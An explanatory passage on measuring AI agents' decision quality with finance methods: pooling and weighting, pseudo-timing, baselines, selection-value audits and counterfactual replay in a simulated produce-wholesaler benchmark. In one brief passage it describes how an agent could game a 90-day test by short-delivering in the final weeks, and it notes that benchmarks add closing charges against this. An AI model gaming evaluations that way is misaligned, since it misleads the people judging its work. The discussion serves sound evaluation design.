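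Fama had already addressed a version of this objection in 1998, after a referee raised it. He agrees that weighting months equally can understate an effect when cases bunch together. He therefore divides each month's abnormal return by an estimate of its standard deviation before averaging, so that months with more precise averages count for more. If single results in the example are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of a busy month's 40 results has a standard deviation about 4.5 times smaller than the average of a quiet month's two. Each busy month then gets about 4.5 times the weight of a quiet one, and the overall average becomes −1.4%.

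But weighting months by precision can understate the harm per decision. Decisions made in the same month often succeed or fail together, and then 40 of them carry much less information than 40 independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1 between results in the same month, a busy month gets about 2.1 times the weight of a quiet one, and the average shrinks to −0.9%, even though the 80 bad decisions did just as much harm as before. Fama also allows any other weights that suit the hypothesis under test, so an evaluator who cares about harm per decision can weight each month by its number of decisions, which returns the average to −2.4%.

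The per-decision average is still open to Eckbo, Masulis and Norli's objection that nobody can split a fixed budget equally among an unknown number of cases. Owners can avoid this problem by paying $1,000 for each decision as it comes, but then they need 20 times as much money in a busy month as in a quiet one.

Kothari and Warner find no clear winner between the two methods. Both have low power to detect effects large enough to interest an economist, and both can produce false positives. The choice therefore depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If an agent screens loan applications, decisions should count equally, because each wrongful refusal hurts a separate person just as much in a busy month as in a quiet one. If the agent invests a similar sum every month, weighting months equally is closer to what the owner experiences.

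### Small cases and large ones

Within a month, an evaluator can count every company equally or weight each by its total market value. With value weights, a company worth $10 billion counts 100 times as much as one worth $100 million. Fama reports how this changed the apparent effect of selling shares. The figures are monthly three-factor alphas over the five years after a sale:

| | Equal weights | Value weights |
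|---|---|---|
| Listed companies selling more shares, 1975–92 | −0.42% (t = −4.8) | −0.14% (t = −1.18) |
| Companies selling shares for the first time, without venture capital backing | −0.52% (t = −2.80) | −0.29% (t = −1.84) |

For the listed companies, the monthly shortfalls add up to about 25 percentage points over five years with equal weights and about 8 with value weights. The equal-weighted result is far beyond the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the value-weighted result falls well short of it.

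Fama trusts the value-weighted figure more because the usual models predict the returns of small companies badly. The three-factor model overestimated what small, fast-growing companies would normally have earned in those years, and most companies that sold shares were of that kind. Equal weights give such errors more influence. Fama disputes the alternative explanation, that the effect really is larger among small companies because investors misprice them more. He argues that neither of the two behavioural theories he reviews predicts this, and that psychologists find the same biases in experts as in students.

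Loughran and Ritter count value-weighted regressions among the tests with low power, and the imprecision of this estimate lends some support to that view. A t-statistic of −1.18 implies a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the value-weighted alpha runs from roughly −0.38% to +0.10% a month. The interval includes zero, but also an effect almost as large as the equal-weighted estimate.

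Pooling years raises the same problem as pooling companies. *The Persistence of Long-Run Abnormal Returns Following Stock Repurchases and Offerings* finds no underperformance among 1,826 share sales from 2003 to 2012. Those sales make up 27% of the full sample, so an average that counts every sale equally gives 73% of the weight to an earlier period with a different pattern. Someone forecasting returns after the next sale would want the later figure.

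### How luck can look like bad timing

Months with many decisions can turn out badly because the decision-makers chose the wrong moment, or because executives took the opportunity to sell overpriced shares. The same pattern can appear by chance when good results lead to more decisions. Finance researchers call this *pseudo-timing*, and Paul Schultz proposed it in 2003 to explain the poor returns of newly listed companies.

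Suppose an agent makes one decision in month 1. Each month, all of that month's decisions either gain 10 points on the baseline or lose 10, with equal probability, and nobody can predict which. If month 1 goes well, the owner lets the agent make three decisions in month 2. If it goes badly, the agent makes only one. There are four equally likely histories:

| Month 1 | Month 2 | Number of decisions | Average per decision | Average per month |
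|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | 1, then 3 | +10 | +10 |
| +10 | −10 | 1, then 3 | −5 | 0 |
| −10 | +10 | 1, then 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | −10 | 1, then 1 | −10 | −10 |
| **Average of the four** | | | **−1.25** | **0** |

No decision in the table had a negative expected value, yet an evaluator who averages over decisions should expect to find a loss of 1.25 points. The two extra decisions after a good month lower the average from 0 to −5 if the next month is bad, but they can't raise it if the next month is good, because every decision then gains 10 points. Pooling all 12 decisions from the four histories would give an average of exactly zero, but an evaluator usually has only one history.

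To tell real timing from pseudo-timing, the evaluator can check whether the number of decisions at the start of a month predicts how the month turns out. In the example it doesn't, since a month with three decisions is as likely to go well as badly. But this check is also biased in a short record. The only history in which both the number of decisions and the results change is +10 followed by −10, and there the month with more decisions has the worse result.

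Researchers disagree about how much pseudo market timing explains the poor long-run returns after share sales. Kothari and Warner called the issue unresolved in 2006. Dahlquist and de Jong (2008), in *Pseudo market timing*, accept that the mechanism could produce negative averages but argue that it is unlikely to explain the poor returns. An AI agent may be more exposed to this mechanism than a company, because an owner can multiply the agent's workload overnight after one good month.

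### Who decides how much money is at stake

Owners often respond to good results by adding money, which gives later periods more weight in the dollar result. Suppose an owner gives an agent $100, and the agent turns it into $150 in the first year. The owner then adds $850, for a total of $1,000. In the second year the agent loses 20%, leaving $800.

The *time-weighted return* compounds the return of each period and ignores how much money was in the account. Here it is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, a gain of 20% over two years, or 9.5% a year. The *money-weighted return* is the single yearly rate that would turn the owner's actual deposits into the final balance:

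100(1 + r)² + 850(1 + r) = 800

The solution is r = −14.5% a year. The owner put in $950 and has $800 left, so the negative return reflects the owner's loss. But if the owner alone chose when to deposit the $850, r is a poor measure of the agent's performance, because the agent didn't control how much more money it managed in its bad year than in its good one. The time-weighted return excludes the effect of the deposit's timing.

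If the agent asked for the $850 or could draw on a credit line, the size of the budget was one of its decisions, so the money-weighted return is the better measure. But this return is as vulnerable to pseudo-timing as the per-decision average, so one badly timed deposit is weak evidence of poor judgement.

Many agents fall between these cases because they can't enlarge their budget but can leave part of it unused. Suppose an agent with $1,000 invests $200 and loses $20. It has lost 10% of the invested money but 2% of the whole account. If the agent was free to hold cash, the evaluator should use the return on the whole account, since keeping money out of a bad market is also a decision.

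### Pooling results from different markets

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models budgets of this kind. Six of the strongest models in early 2026 traded real money on prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Each account started with $10,000, and a model could not add money, borrow or move funds between accounts. With no deposits or withdrawals, an account's time-weighted and money-weighted returns are the same.

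The models traded on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March. They also traded on a second exchange, Polymarket, from 9 February.

| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | −0.09% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | 424 | −1.85% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | −0.42% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | −2.68% | 86 |
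| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | −1.81% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 0.00% | 0 |

The average account lost 24.0% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket, a ratio of about 21 to 1. Part of the gap comes from how long and how much the models traded. The Polymarket accounts were open for only four weeks, and one of the six never made a trade. Per trade, the models lost an average of $4.93 on Kalshi and $1.42 on Polymarket, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.5 lost more per trade on Polymarket.

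Comparing the same weeks should help, but the published figures are hard to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues report an average Kalshi loss of 22.6% from 9 February to 9 March. Their account values imply a loss of only about 11% from 14 February onward, so about half of the total loss would have had to occur in the first five days.

The models also had different tasks on the two exchanges. On Kalshi they chose from a fixed list of 29 series of markets, and weather bets made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. On Polymarket they could search the whole exchange. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the models lost less on Polymarket because they picked better markets or because the prices were more favourable. A single average over both exchanges would mostly measure how much weather betting it included.

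Even on one exchange, agents rank differently by win rate than by return. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions and lost 1.85% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and almost broke even. A win rate ignores the size of the bet and the price. Someone who buys contracts at 20 cents makes money by winning one time in four. On Kalshi, Grok 4.20 again had the highest win rate, but a single settlement cost it $928, equal to nearly half its total loss of $2,001.

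*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) attributes the gap between the exchanges to measuring agents by profit, which mixes accuracy with timing, bet size and appetite for risk. The benchmark scores stated probabilities instead, so a forecast counts the same whether the agent would have bet $10 or $1,000 on it. This tests forecasting more cleanly, but it can't show whether an agent knows when to bet heavily.

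Pooling trades across exchanges can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent R loses an average of 20% per trade on Kalshi and 1% on Polymarket, while agent S loses 24% and 2%. R is better on both exchanges. But if R makes 90 of its 100 trades on Kalshi and S makes 50 of its 100 there, R's overall average is −18.1% and S's is −13.0%. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*. If the agents chose where to trade, S deserves some credit for avoiding the harder exchange. If the evaluator assigned the trades, the reversal reflects only the assignment, and the evaluator should weight the exchanges the same way for both agents. If Kalshi gets 80% of the weight for both, R again ranks first, with an average of −16.2% to S's −19.6%.

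## Baselines that separate the agent's choice from its circumstances

Some decisions don't affect the outcome an evaluator measures. The tomato wholesaler, for example, is too small to move the market price of tomatoes. Suppose its agent can either fix a price today for a delivery in a month or wait and pay the market price at delivery. The market price will be the same either way, so a month later the evaluator knows what each choice would have cost. The same is true for someone who buys a few hundred shares of a large company.

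The evaluator can then score every alternative on the same events, and only has to choose a fair baseline from among them. If tomato prices rose all year, an agent that locked in every price would have saved money even if it knew nothing about the tomato market.

### Four verdicts on one purchase

Suppose an agent picks one company from a list of 50, and the shares return 12% over the next year.

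| Baseline | Baseline's return | Agent's apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | +12 points |
| Market index | 7% | +5 points |
| One similar company | 10% | +2 points |
| Random company from the same list (average) | 13% | −1 point |

A baseline of zero return is right for an owner whose money would otherwise have earned nothing. It also introduces little error over a day or two. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) puts the US market's average daily return at about 0.05%, while a share that joins the S&P 500 moves by 1% to 4% in a day. But over a year, 0.05% a day adds up to about 12%, and an evaluator who uses a zero baseline credits all of it to the agent.

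Comparing an agent's return with a market index removes the effect of a general rise in the market, but not the advantage of choosing from a list of stocks that did well. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested agents on 56 of today's largest US companies. An equal investment in each of the 56 returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund SPY, because companies that are among the largest today are those that did well. An agent that picked at random from the list would have beaten SPY by about 23 percentage points on average. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), a follow-up on trading around news, therefore used the average return of the 56 stocks as its main baseline.

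Unlike an index, a factor model also removes the return on the style of an agent's choices, such as a preference for small or fast-growing companies. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark on Chinese shares, explains that an agent that favors volatile shares will do well if they rally, even if it knows nothing about individual companies. The benchmark splits each agent's return into a part common to all the shares, a part from style, and a remainder that roughly measures stock picking.

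### The bad-model problem

Every baseline is a little wrong, and compounding enlarges the error. Fama calls this the *bad-model problem* and shows that it gets worse with time even when monthly results are simply added up. Suppose the baseline is too low by x each month, and the agent's monthly result has a standard deviation of σ. Over N months the false gain adds up to Nx. Random ups and downs partly cancel, so the standard error of the total is only σ√N. For an agent with no skill, the expected t-statistic is therefore:

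t = Nx / (σ√N) = (x / σ)√N

Any constant error in the baseline, however small, will eventually become statistically significant. If the error is 0.3 points a month and the monthly standard deviation is 1.5 points, the false gain after a year is 3.6 points with a standard error of 5.2, so t is about 0.7, which is not significant. After 100 months the false gain is 30 points with a standard error of 15, and t reaches 2. After 400 months t is 4. Averaging the months instead of adding them gives the same t, because the error stays at 0.3 while the standard error shrinks.

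Adding more decisions doesn't help either, because it reduces σ but leaves x unchanged, so the false finding appears sooner. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu make the same point about studies that pool events from many dates. In their example, an evaluator overestimates a group of shares' sensitivity to the market by 0.1. If the market earns 6% a year more than Treasury bills, the baseline is too high by 0.6 points a year, and the shares seem to fall 1.8 points behind it over three years. Earlier research on mergers had reported a three-year effect of −4% for buyers in general and +1.6% for those that paid in cash. An error of 0.1 is easy to make, and the resulting 1.8 points would account for almost half of the first figure and are larger than the second.

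Short windows are safer, but a baseline error can still distort the result. The same error of 0.1 shifts the estimate by 0.6 points on a single day when the market moves 6%, as much as in an ordinary year. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu re-examined a study of companies with political connections during the 2008 financial crisis, when the market moved that much on several of the days studied. The large benefit found with the usual baselines disappeared when they used a better-fitting one.

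Fama distinguishes two sources of error. The first is that a model may describe normal returns wrongly, as the standard models do for small companies. The second is that even a perfect model would miss patterns that arise by chance in a particular period. If software companies happened to do well for ten years, an agent that tended to choose them would seem skilled when compared with a baseline that was right on average over a century.

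*Measuring long-horizon security price performance* (Kothari and Warner, 1997) found that the usual multi-year tests, with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, sometimes reported a nonexistent effect more than 30% of the time. This held for many different baseline models. The significance tests are partly at fault, since Kothari and Warner expected other tests on the same data to do better. An evaluator can still calculate how large an error in the baseline would erase the result. If an agent beats its baseline by 0.2 points a month and other reasonable baselines differ from that one by 0.3 points, the result is weak evidence of skill, however high the t-statistic.

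### Matched cases

A matched baseline avoids an explicit model. As Barber and Lyon recommend, the evaluator compares each company with one of similar size and a similar ratio of accounting value to share price. The choice of characteristics can determine the result. In research Fama cites on companies that had just gone public, a dollar invested in them was worth only about 70% as much after five years as a dollar invested in companies of similar size. When researchers also matched on the accounting ratio, the figure rose to slightly more than 100%. The newly public companies had performed about as well as similar companies, and small, fast-growing companies in general had performed badly.

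Fama doesn't think matching fully solves the problem, because size and the accounting ratio don't capture everything that affects returns. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu prefer to match on past returns. They choose a weighted mix of companies without the event whose earlier returns followed those of the event companies as closely as possible, and use the mix's later return as the baseline. Statisticians call this a *synthetic control*. It doesn't require a list of factors, but it assumes that companies whose returns moved together before the event would have continued to do so without it.

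Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu tested factor models and synthetic controls on merger contests in which several companies bid for the same target. The losing bidders give a fairly good picture of what would have happened to the winner without the merger. Compared with that benchmark, the factor models did badly, and the synthetic controls got only weak support. They conclude that long-run studies should look for natural comparisons like these contests instead of relying on models.

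The owner of an agent can often create such a comparison by randomly assigning each case to the agent or the existing policy. With enough cases, the two groups will be similar even in ways that nobody thought to match, so the difference between their average outcomes measures the agent's deployment value. It doesn't explain why the agent did better or worse.

A match also has to be about as volatile as the case if the evaluator compares logarithms of returns or typical results. Suppose a share and a broad portfolio both earn 1% a month on average, with monthly standard deviations of 12% and 4%. The average logarithm of a return is lower than the average return by roughly half the variance, or 0.72 points a month for the share and 0.08 for the portfolio. Over three years the share falls behind by about 23 points on the logarithmic scale, even though the average monthly returns are equal. Goldsmith-Pinkham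 and Lyu consider an index a poor baseline for buy-and-hold returns for this reason. The problem is smaller if the evaluator compares plain averages of compounded returns, which would be equal in this example if the months were independent.

### Random stocks from the same sector

With a random-choice baseline, the evaluator compares the agent with a random picker that has the same opportunities. Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, makes this comparison for every trade. Six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta traded three stretches of US market history: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market from January to November 2026. After every fifth trading day, a model received prices, indicators and recent headlines, and could buy or sell any of 56 stocks. The 91 runs produced 9,101 buys and sells.

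Wang compared each stock's return with SPY's after 1, 5 and 20 trading days. A buy counts as good if the stock beats SPY, and a sell counts as good if the stock trails it. After 20 days, the stocks that the agents had bought were ahead of SPY by 1.01% on average (t = 2.8), but the stocks they had sold were also ahead, by 0.94%. The agents therefore gained almost nothing by buying one group and selling the other, although the purchases alone would have looked like evidence of skill.

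To remove the advantage of the list, Wang replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector, kept the day and direction the same, and repeated this 1,000 times. A run's percentile is the share of these random versions that its actual five-day result beat, so an agent without skill should average 50. The 91 runs averaged 54. Seven were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, slightly more at each end than the four or five expected by chance.

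Wang also tested whole portfolios by keeping each run's daily weights and swapping the stocks, 200 times per run. The agents' portfolios averaged the 48th percentile when the replacement stocks came from the same sectors and the 55th when they came from any sector. The agents' choice of sectors may therefore have helped a little, which the same-sector comparison can't measure.

Swapping stocks also gives no credit for deciding how much to invest. For that, Wang used a regression on four factors (the market, company size, growth and recent price trends). The results for GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged over six runs per period with company names hidden, differ sharply from a comparison with the index:

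| Period | Return | Return minus SPY's | Alpha per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +0.9% | −16.3 points | −8.4% |
| 2022 | −3.7% | +14.9 points | −3.0% |
| 2026 | +7.8% | −4.3 points | +3.5% |

The model did much better than the index in 2022 and worse in 2026, but its alpha was negative in 2022 and positive in 2026. It kept much of its money in cash, and its sensitivity to the market was only about 0.3 in all three periods, which helps against the index when the market falls and hurts when it rises. The 2022 result would be better evidence of foresight if the model had invested heavily in the other two periods. In the 2020 crash, the agents as a group timed the market badly. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the peak, 14% at the bottom and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

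None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha; the largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79. In the median run, exposure to the four factors accounted for 78% of the return. Wang calculates this share by adding up the absolute values of the factors' contributions and dividing by the same sum with alpha's absolute value included. For example, if the market contributed +6 points, growth −1, recent trends +1 and alpha −2, the factors account for 8 points out of 10, or 80%.

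A single run is weak evidence about an agent's skill. The typical standard error of its alpha was 7.2 points a year, so a test would miss a true advantage of 5 points about nine times in ten. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, which makes a large advantage for agents of this kind unlikely. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) also found no significant alpha for the two agents it tested, FinMem and FinAgent. Wang's agents used only public prices and headlines, so the result doesn't extend to an agent with better information.

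A random-choice baseline can't distinguish skill from memory, because a model that learned in training which shares had risen would easily beat random picks. In the follow-up, Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's ticker and the dates of an earnings announcement, and asked which way the share would move. It was right 59.2% of the time for announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% for later ones. An evaluator therefore has to look separately at events after the cutoff.

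### Splitting an agent's value in two

An agent can also earn money through the kind of action it favours. If shares tend to rise around earnings announcements, an agent that buys before many of them will profit even if it picks the announcements at random. *Agent Policy-Value Audit* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates that profit from what the agent earns by picking well.

In the case of the tomatoes, let a be 1 if the buyer fixes the price and 0 if the buyer waits. Let r be how far the market price ends up above the fixed price. With A for the agent, B for the baseline policy, and N deliveries, the three quantities are:

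- **Deployment value:** V = (1/N) Σ (a_A − a_B) r
- **Composition benchmark:** C = the average V when the agent's changes fall on randomly chosen cases
- **Selection value:** S = V − C

Deliveries on which the agent and the baseline agree add nothing to V. Suppose there are four deliveries, and the market price ends up 4% above the fixed price, 2% above it, equal to it, and 2% below it. The baseline policy always waits. The agent fixes the price of the first and last deliveries, which saves 4% and loses 2%, so V is (4% − 2%) / 4 = 0.5%. V also averages 0.5% across the six possible pairs of deliveries. The agent saved money, but no more than a buyer who picked two deliveries at random would save on average, so S is zero.

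Trading agents can also sell short (bet that a share will fall), so the audit keeps the number of each type of change fixed. If an agent turned 294 decisions to stay out into purchases, every random version also has 294 such purchases, spread over the events where the baseline stayed out.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 723 earnings announcements by 44 US consumer companies between 2020 and 2024. The baseline was a fixed rule based on a statistical forecast. The agent, built on a Llama model, read the forecast along with social media posts about the company, and could overrule the rule. It did so 310 times. The payoff was the share's return over the three days around the announcement, after subtracting a four-factor baseline. In basis points per announcement, the result splits as follows (rounded):

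| Agent's change to the rule | Number | Deployment value | Composition benchmark | Selection value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out → buy | 294 | +19.4 | +27.4 | −8.0 |
| Stay out → sell short | 8 | +1.6 | −0.7 | +2.4 |
| Other | 8 | −5.8 | −0.9 | −4.9 |
| **Total** | **310** | **+15.2** | **+25.8** | **−10.6** |

Shares rose by an average of 67 basis points at the announcements where the rule did not buy. The agent's 294 purchases earned an average of only 48 basis points, so random purchases would have done better. Returns averaged well above zero even though the factor model had already removed the usual influences. An evaluator who trusted the model and tested the agent against zero would have credited the agent with the 48 basis points.

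The negative selection value doesn't show that the agent picked badly. The agent's result was at the 32nd percentile of the random versions, which is unremarkable, and almost half of the shortfall came from the eight changes in the "other" row. The audit could reliably detect only a selection value of about 142 basis points or more per change, twice the average rise the agent was trying to exploit. The deployment value is just as uncertain, with a 95% interval from −45 to +69 basis points, and trading costs reduce the estimate to −1.2.

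### Why more data makes a wrongly centred test worse

To check the audit, Chen and colleagues simulated agents with no skill. Each made the same mix of changes as the real agent, but at randomly chosen announcements, using the real returns for those announcements. A test of deployment value against zero, with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, falsely detected skill in 11.6% of these agents, compared with 5.3% for the audit. The audit had somewhat less power to detect skill when it was present. When the simulated agents were skilled, so that 60% of their purchases went up instead of the usual 52%, the audit detected the skill 78% of the time and the test against zero detected it 85% of the time.

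The types of change matter as well as their number. When Chen and colleagues fixed only the total number of changes, the false-positive rate fell to 2.1%, but power also fell, to 67%.

A larger sample would have made the test against zero worse. Suppose an agent with no skill has a composition benchmark of 25 basis points, and its payoffs are independent with a standard deviation of 500. As the number of events grows, the estimate settles ever more firmly on 25, which is further and further from zero in units of the standard error:

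| Events | Standard error | Chance that the test against zero reports skill | Chance that a test against 25 reports skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 13% | 5% |
| 400 | 25 | 26% | 5% |
| 1,600 | 12.5 | 64% | 5% |
| 6,400 | 6.25 | 99% | 5% |

The arithmetic is the same as in the bad-model problem, with events in place of months. In simulations with larger samples, larger average returns and more frequent changes, Chen and colleagues found that the test against zero had false-positive rates of up to 88%, while the audit's rate stayed between 4% and 7%. The test against zero is still the right one for measuring deployment value, because the agent did make the owner 25 basis points per event.

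### Are the cases interchangeable?

The audit's significance test assumes that the eligible events are *exchangeable*, meaning that an agent without skill would be equally likely to act on any of them. But real agents have habits. For example, an agent that reads social media will act more often on companies that people post about. If those companies happened to do well, the habit would look like skill in the audit.

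Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't verify this assumption, and they tested how much it matters. They simulated agents that preferred volatile, smaller companies with many posts. The audit classified only 1.3% to 2.0% of them as skilled, so on these data the preference made the audit too strict, presumably because the preferred companies did slightly worse than the rest. With other data the error could go the other way. They also repeated the real comparison with random versions that kept each change within the same year, within the same company, or among events on which the agent was about equally likely to act. The agent stayed between the 13th and 34th percentiles. They add that only the significance test needs exchangeable events, since the split into C and S is arithmetic. Readers who doubt the assumption can treat S as only a comparison with random picks.

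Finer comparison groups can make a test less fair. If an agent has worked out that volatile companies' shares tend to rise after earnings announcements, buying them is a good choice, but an evaluator who compares volatile companies only with one another gives it no credit for that discovery. The evaluator therefore has to choose groups that suit the skill being measured, and should fix them before seeing the results, as Chen and colleagues did for most of their groups.

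Holding the mix of actions fixed has a similar drawback. If an agent buys often because it correctly predicts that most shares will rise, its selection value doesn't reflect that prediction, because every random version buys just as often. If an agent buys every time, reassigning its actions changes nothing. One agent in Wang's follow-up bought after 96% of the bad-news price drops in the sample, so its result could hardly differ from that of buying after all of them.

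Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the composition benchmark includes skill in how often to act, so they want evaluators to report deployment value and selection value side by side. An agent with no selection value may still be worth using if its deployment value exceeds its costs.

A fixed rule can help show whether a high composition benchmark reflects judgement or habit. Buying at all 547 announcements where the baseline stayed out would have added about 51 basis points per announcement before costs, more than three times what the agent added. The average rise had been almost the same before 2020, at 69 basis points, so the agent's builders could have known about it. If frequent buying was a judgement, the agent should have bought far more often. However, the pattern isn't dependable. Wang found that buying before each of 598 announcements by large companies earned 18 basis points after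 costs, almost all of it in 2020, and no agent beat that rule.

The audit also requires that the agent's actions don't change the outcomes, either at once or later. Fixing the price of one delivery meets this condition. Delivering ten crates short to a restaurant doesn't, because it can change what the restaurant orders later, and no record shows what the restaurant would have ordered after a full delivery. An evaluator could find that out only by restarting the business from the same morning, which is possible in a simulation.

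## When a decision changes the conditions that follow

If an evaluator could restart the wholesaler from the morning of 3 March, they could compare a future in which the agent delivers ten crates short with one in which it buys the emergency crates. Both would start with the same stock, cash and open orders, so any later difference would come from the decision.

The effect of the decision is the difference between the two final results:

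effect = G(s, a, π) − G(s, b, π)

Here s is the state of the business that morning, a is the agent's choice, b is the alternative, and G is the total result at the end of the outcome window. π is the *continuation policy*, which makes all later decisions. If the result depends partly on chance, the evaluator runs each future several times and averages the results. The comparison is more precise if both futures contain the same random events, such as the same late trucks.

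### Who acts next

The continuation policy matters because the cost of one short delivery depends on what happens at the next shortage. As before, a short delivery saves $200 but costs $100 a week in lost orders starting two weeks later, and the window is twelve weeks. Suppose the supplier is ten crates short again in week 5. Another short delivery would save another $200, and a restaurant that has already cut its order doesn't cut it again.

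Three policies could take over after 3 March. A fixed rule covers every shortage with emergency crates. A frozen copy of the agent learns nothing new and always delivers short. The agent itself learns, so it covers later shortages once it has seen a restaurant cut its order. The results below are relative to covering both shortages:

| Who acts after 3 March | Short on 3 March | Covered on 3 March | Effect of the short delivery |
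|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | −$800 | $0 | −$800 |
| Frozen copy | −$600 | −$400 | −$200 |
| Learning agent | −$800 | −$400 | −$400 |

With the fixed rule, the short delivery causes ten weeks of lost orders. The frozen copy would have lost those orders from week 7 anyway, so the first short delivery only makes the loss start four weeks earlier. The learning agent does worse than the frozen copy after a short delivery, because in week 5 it pays $200 to protect an order that is already lost.

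The lesson is worth more if the agent has other customers. Suppose two more restaurants face the same shortage in week 5. After its mistake in March, the learning agent protects both. Without that mistake, it would deliver short to both and lose $400 on each. The effect of the first short delivery is then +$400, so a bad decision is counted as beneficial because the agent learned from it.

An owner who will keep the agent running should use the agent itself as the continuation policy, since it will make the later decisions. A frozen copy of the agent is better for judging the choice apart from later learning. A fixed rule is fairest for comparing several agents, because the same rule then follows every agent's decision.

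The fixed rule also makes the effects of single decisions add up to their combined effect. Suppose the frozen copy delivers short both times and loses $600. When the copy itself is the continuation policy, the effect of the first short delivery is −$200. The effect of the second is +$200, because the restaurant had already cut its order. The two effects add up to zero, even though the deliveries lost $600. If the fixed rule takes over after each decision instead, the effects are −$800 and +$200, which add up to −$600. The sum always matches the combined effect (on average, if chance is involved) when the alternative and the continuation both come from the same baseline policy.

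### A simulated wholesaler with paired worlds

Bansal and colleagues built SMB Bench to make such comparisons possible. In it, a language model runs the buying desk of a produce wholesaler for 90 days. The business sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurant and catering customers. Every morning the model starts a new conversation with only the business records and its own saved notes. It can order from several suppliers and switch on *cover*, a standing instruction to fill any shortfall from a local market at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

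Each of the six businesses has three versions. In the normal version, short deliveries don't reduce later orders. In the customer-loss version they do, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce a customer's volume by two-thirds. The supplier-shock version keeps this customer loss and also makes the cheapest supplier unreliable from day 21. The information available to the model on day 0 is identical in all three versions, so it has to infer which one it is in from what happens later.

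Comparing the normal and customer-loss versions of the same business helps to separate a correct belief from a lucky one. In both versions of one business, Grok 4.7 wrote that nothing in the records showed short deliveries reducing later orders, and it left cover off. This did no harm in the normal version, but in the customer-loss version the unprotected customers' orders fell to between 11% and 20% of their former volume.

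The simulator can also restore any saved morning and continue from there with different decisions.

In a 90-day test, an agent could cheat by delivering less than customers ordered in the last two weeks. This would save money, and the customers wouldn't cut their orders until after the test had ended. The final score therefore includes closing charges. One writes off stock that the business can't expect to sell before it spoils. Another deducts 28 days of lost customer demand, valued at 30% of the selling price. If a restaurant ordered 20 fewer crates a week at $30 each, the deduction would be 4 × 20 × $30 × 0.3 = $720.

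These charges can change which run finishes ahead. In one continuation from day 80, a model made an operating gain of $7,135, more than the archived run it was compared with. But it had bought almost 3.5 tonnes of produce in the last five days, and after the write-offs it finished at $6,276, behind the archived run's $6,576. The $720 charge for lost customers is only an estimate. It equals about seven weeks of lost profit from the tomato wholesaler, and a customer who stays away for a year costs much more.

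### Three models out of sixteen

Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times on each of the 18 business versions and scored 859 of the 864 runs. The baseline was a buying rule that keeps no notes and never adapts. It orders enough from the cheapest supplier to meet expected demand, plus a buffer of a day and a half. The rule earned an average of $6,412 a quarter, and only three models beat it. The table shows those three and two others. "Changed" quarters are those with customer loss or a supplier shock.

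| | Normal quarters | Changed quarters | All quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$10,145 | +$6,551 | +$7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | +$9,346 | +$6,881 | +$7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | +$12,545 | +$4,640 | +$7,275 |
| **Fixed buying rule** | **+$10,051** | **+$4,592** | **+$6,412** |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +$9,401 | −$3,340 | +$907 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +$7,745 | −$8,426 | −$3,036 |

Claude Fable 5.2 beat the rule by about $2,500 in normal quarters but by only $48 in changed ones, so its overall lead is weak evidence that it handles delayed effects well. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon each beat the rule by about $2,000 in changed quarters. Both leads are statistically significant when measured as a share of sales, although Astra's 95% interval, from 0.04 to 4.32 percentage points, barely excludes zero.

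Beating the rule is a modest standard. A scripted buyer that followed wholesalers' usual practices, including cover for every customer from the first day, earned $10,795.

### Replaying the orders a model meant to place

Models often identified a problem in their notes and then did little about it. In one run, GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had sold out seven days in a row, kept ordering far less than suppliers were offering, and ran out on nine of the next ten days. Short deliveries drove customers away in 323 quarters. Models made this connection in writing in 69 of them, and in only 12 of those did they also protect all six customers within three days.

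Acting on a note isn't always right, so Bansal and colleagues used replay to check. They took 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had called for more stock after a week with many empty shelves. The models had raised their orders in only eight. When the researchers replayed the episodes with the intended orders, the quarter's profit rose by between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales. That is a large gain in a simulation where a competent buyer keeps about 3% of sales as profit.

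The better choice in this comparison came from the model's own notes at the time, so the comparison doesn't rely on hindsight. But in every case shelves had recently been empty, so extra stock was especially likely to help. The gain from carrying out an average note could be smaller.

### Learning or drift?

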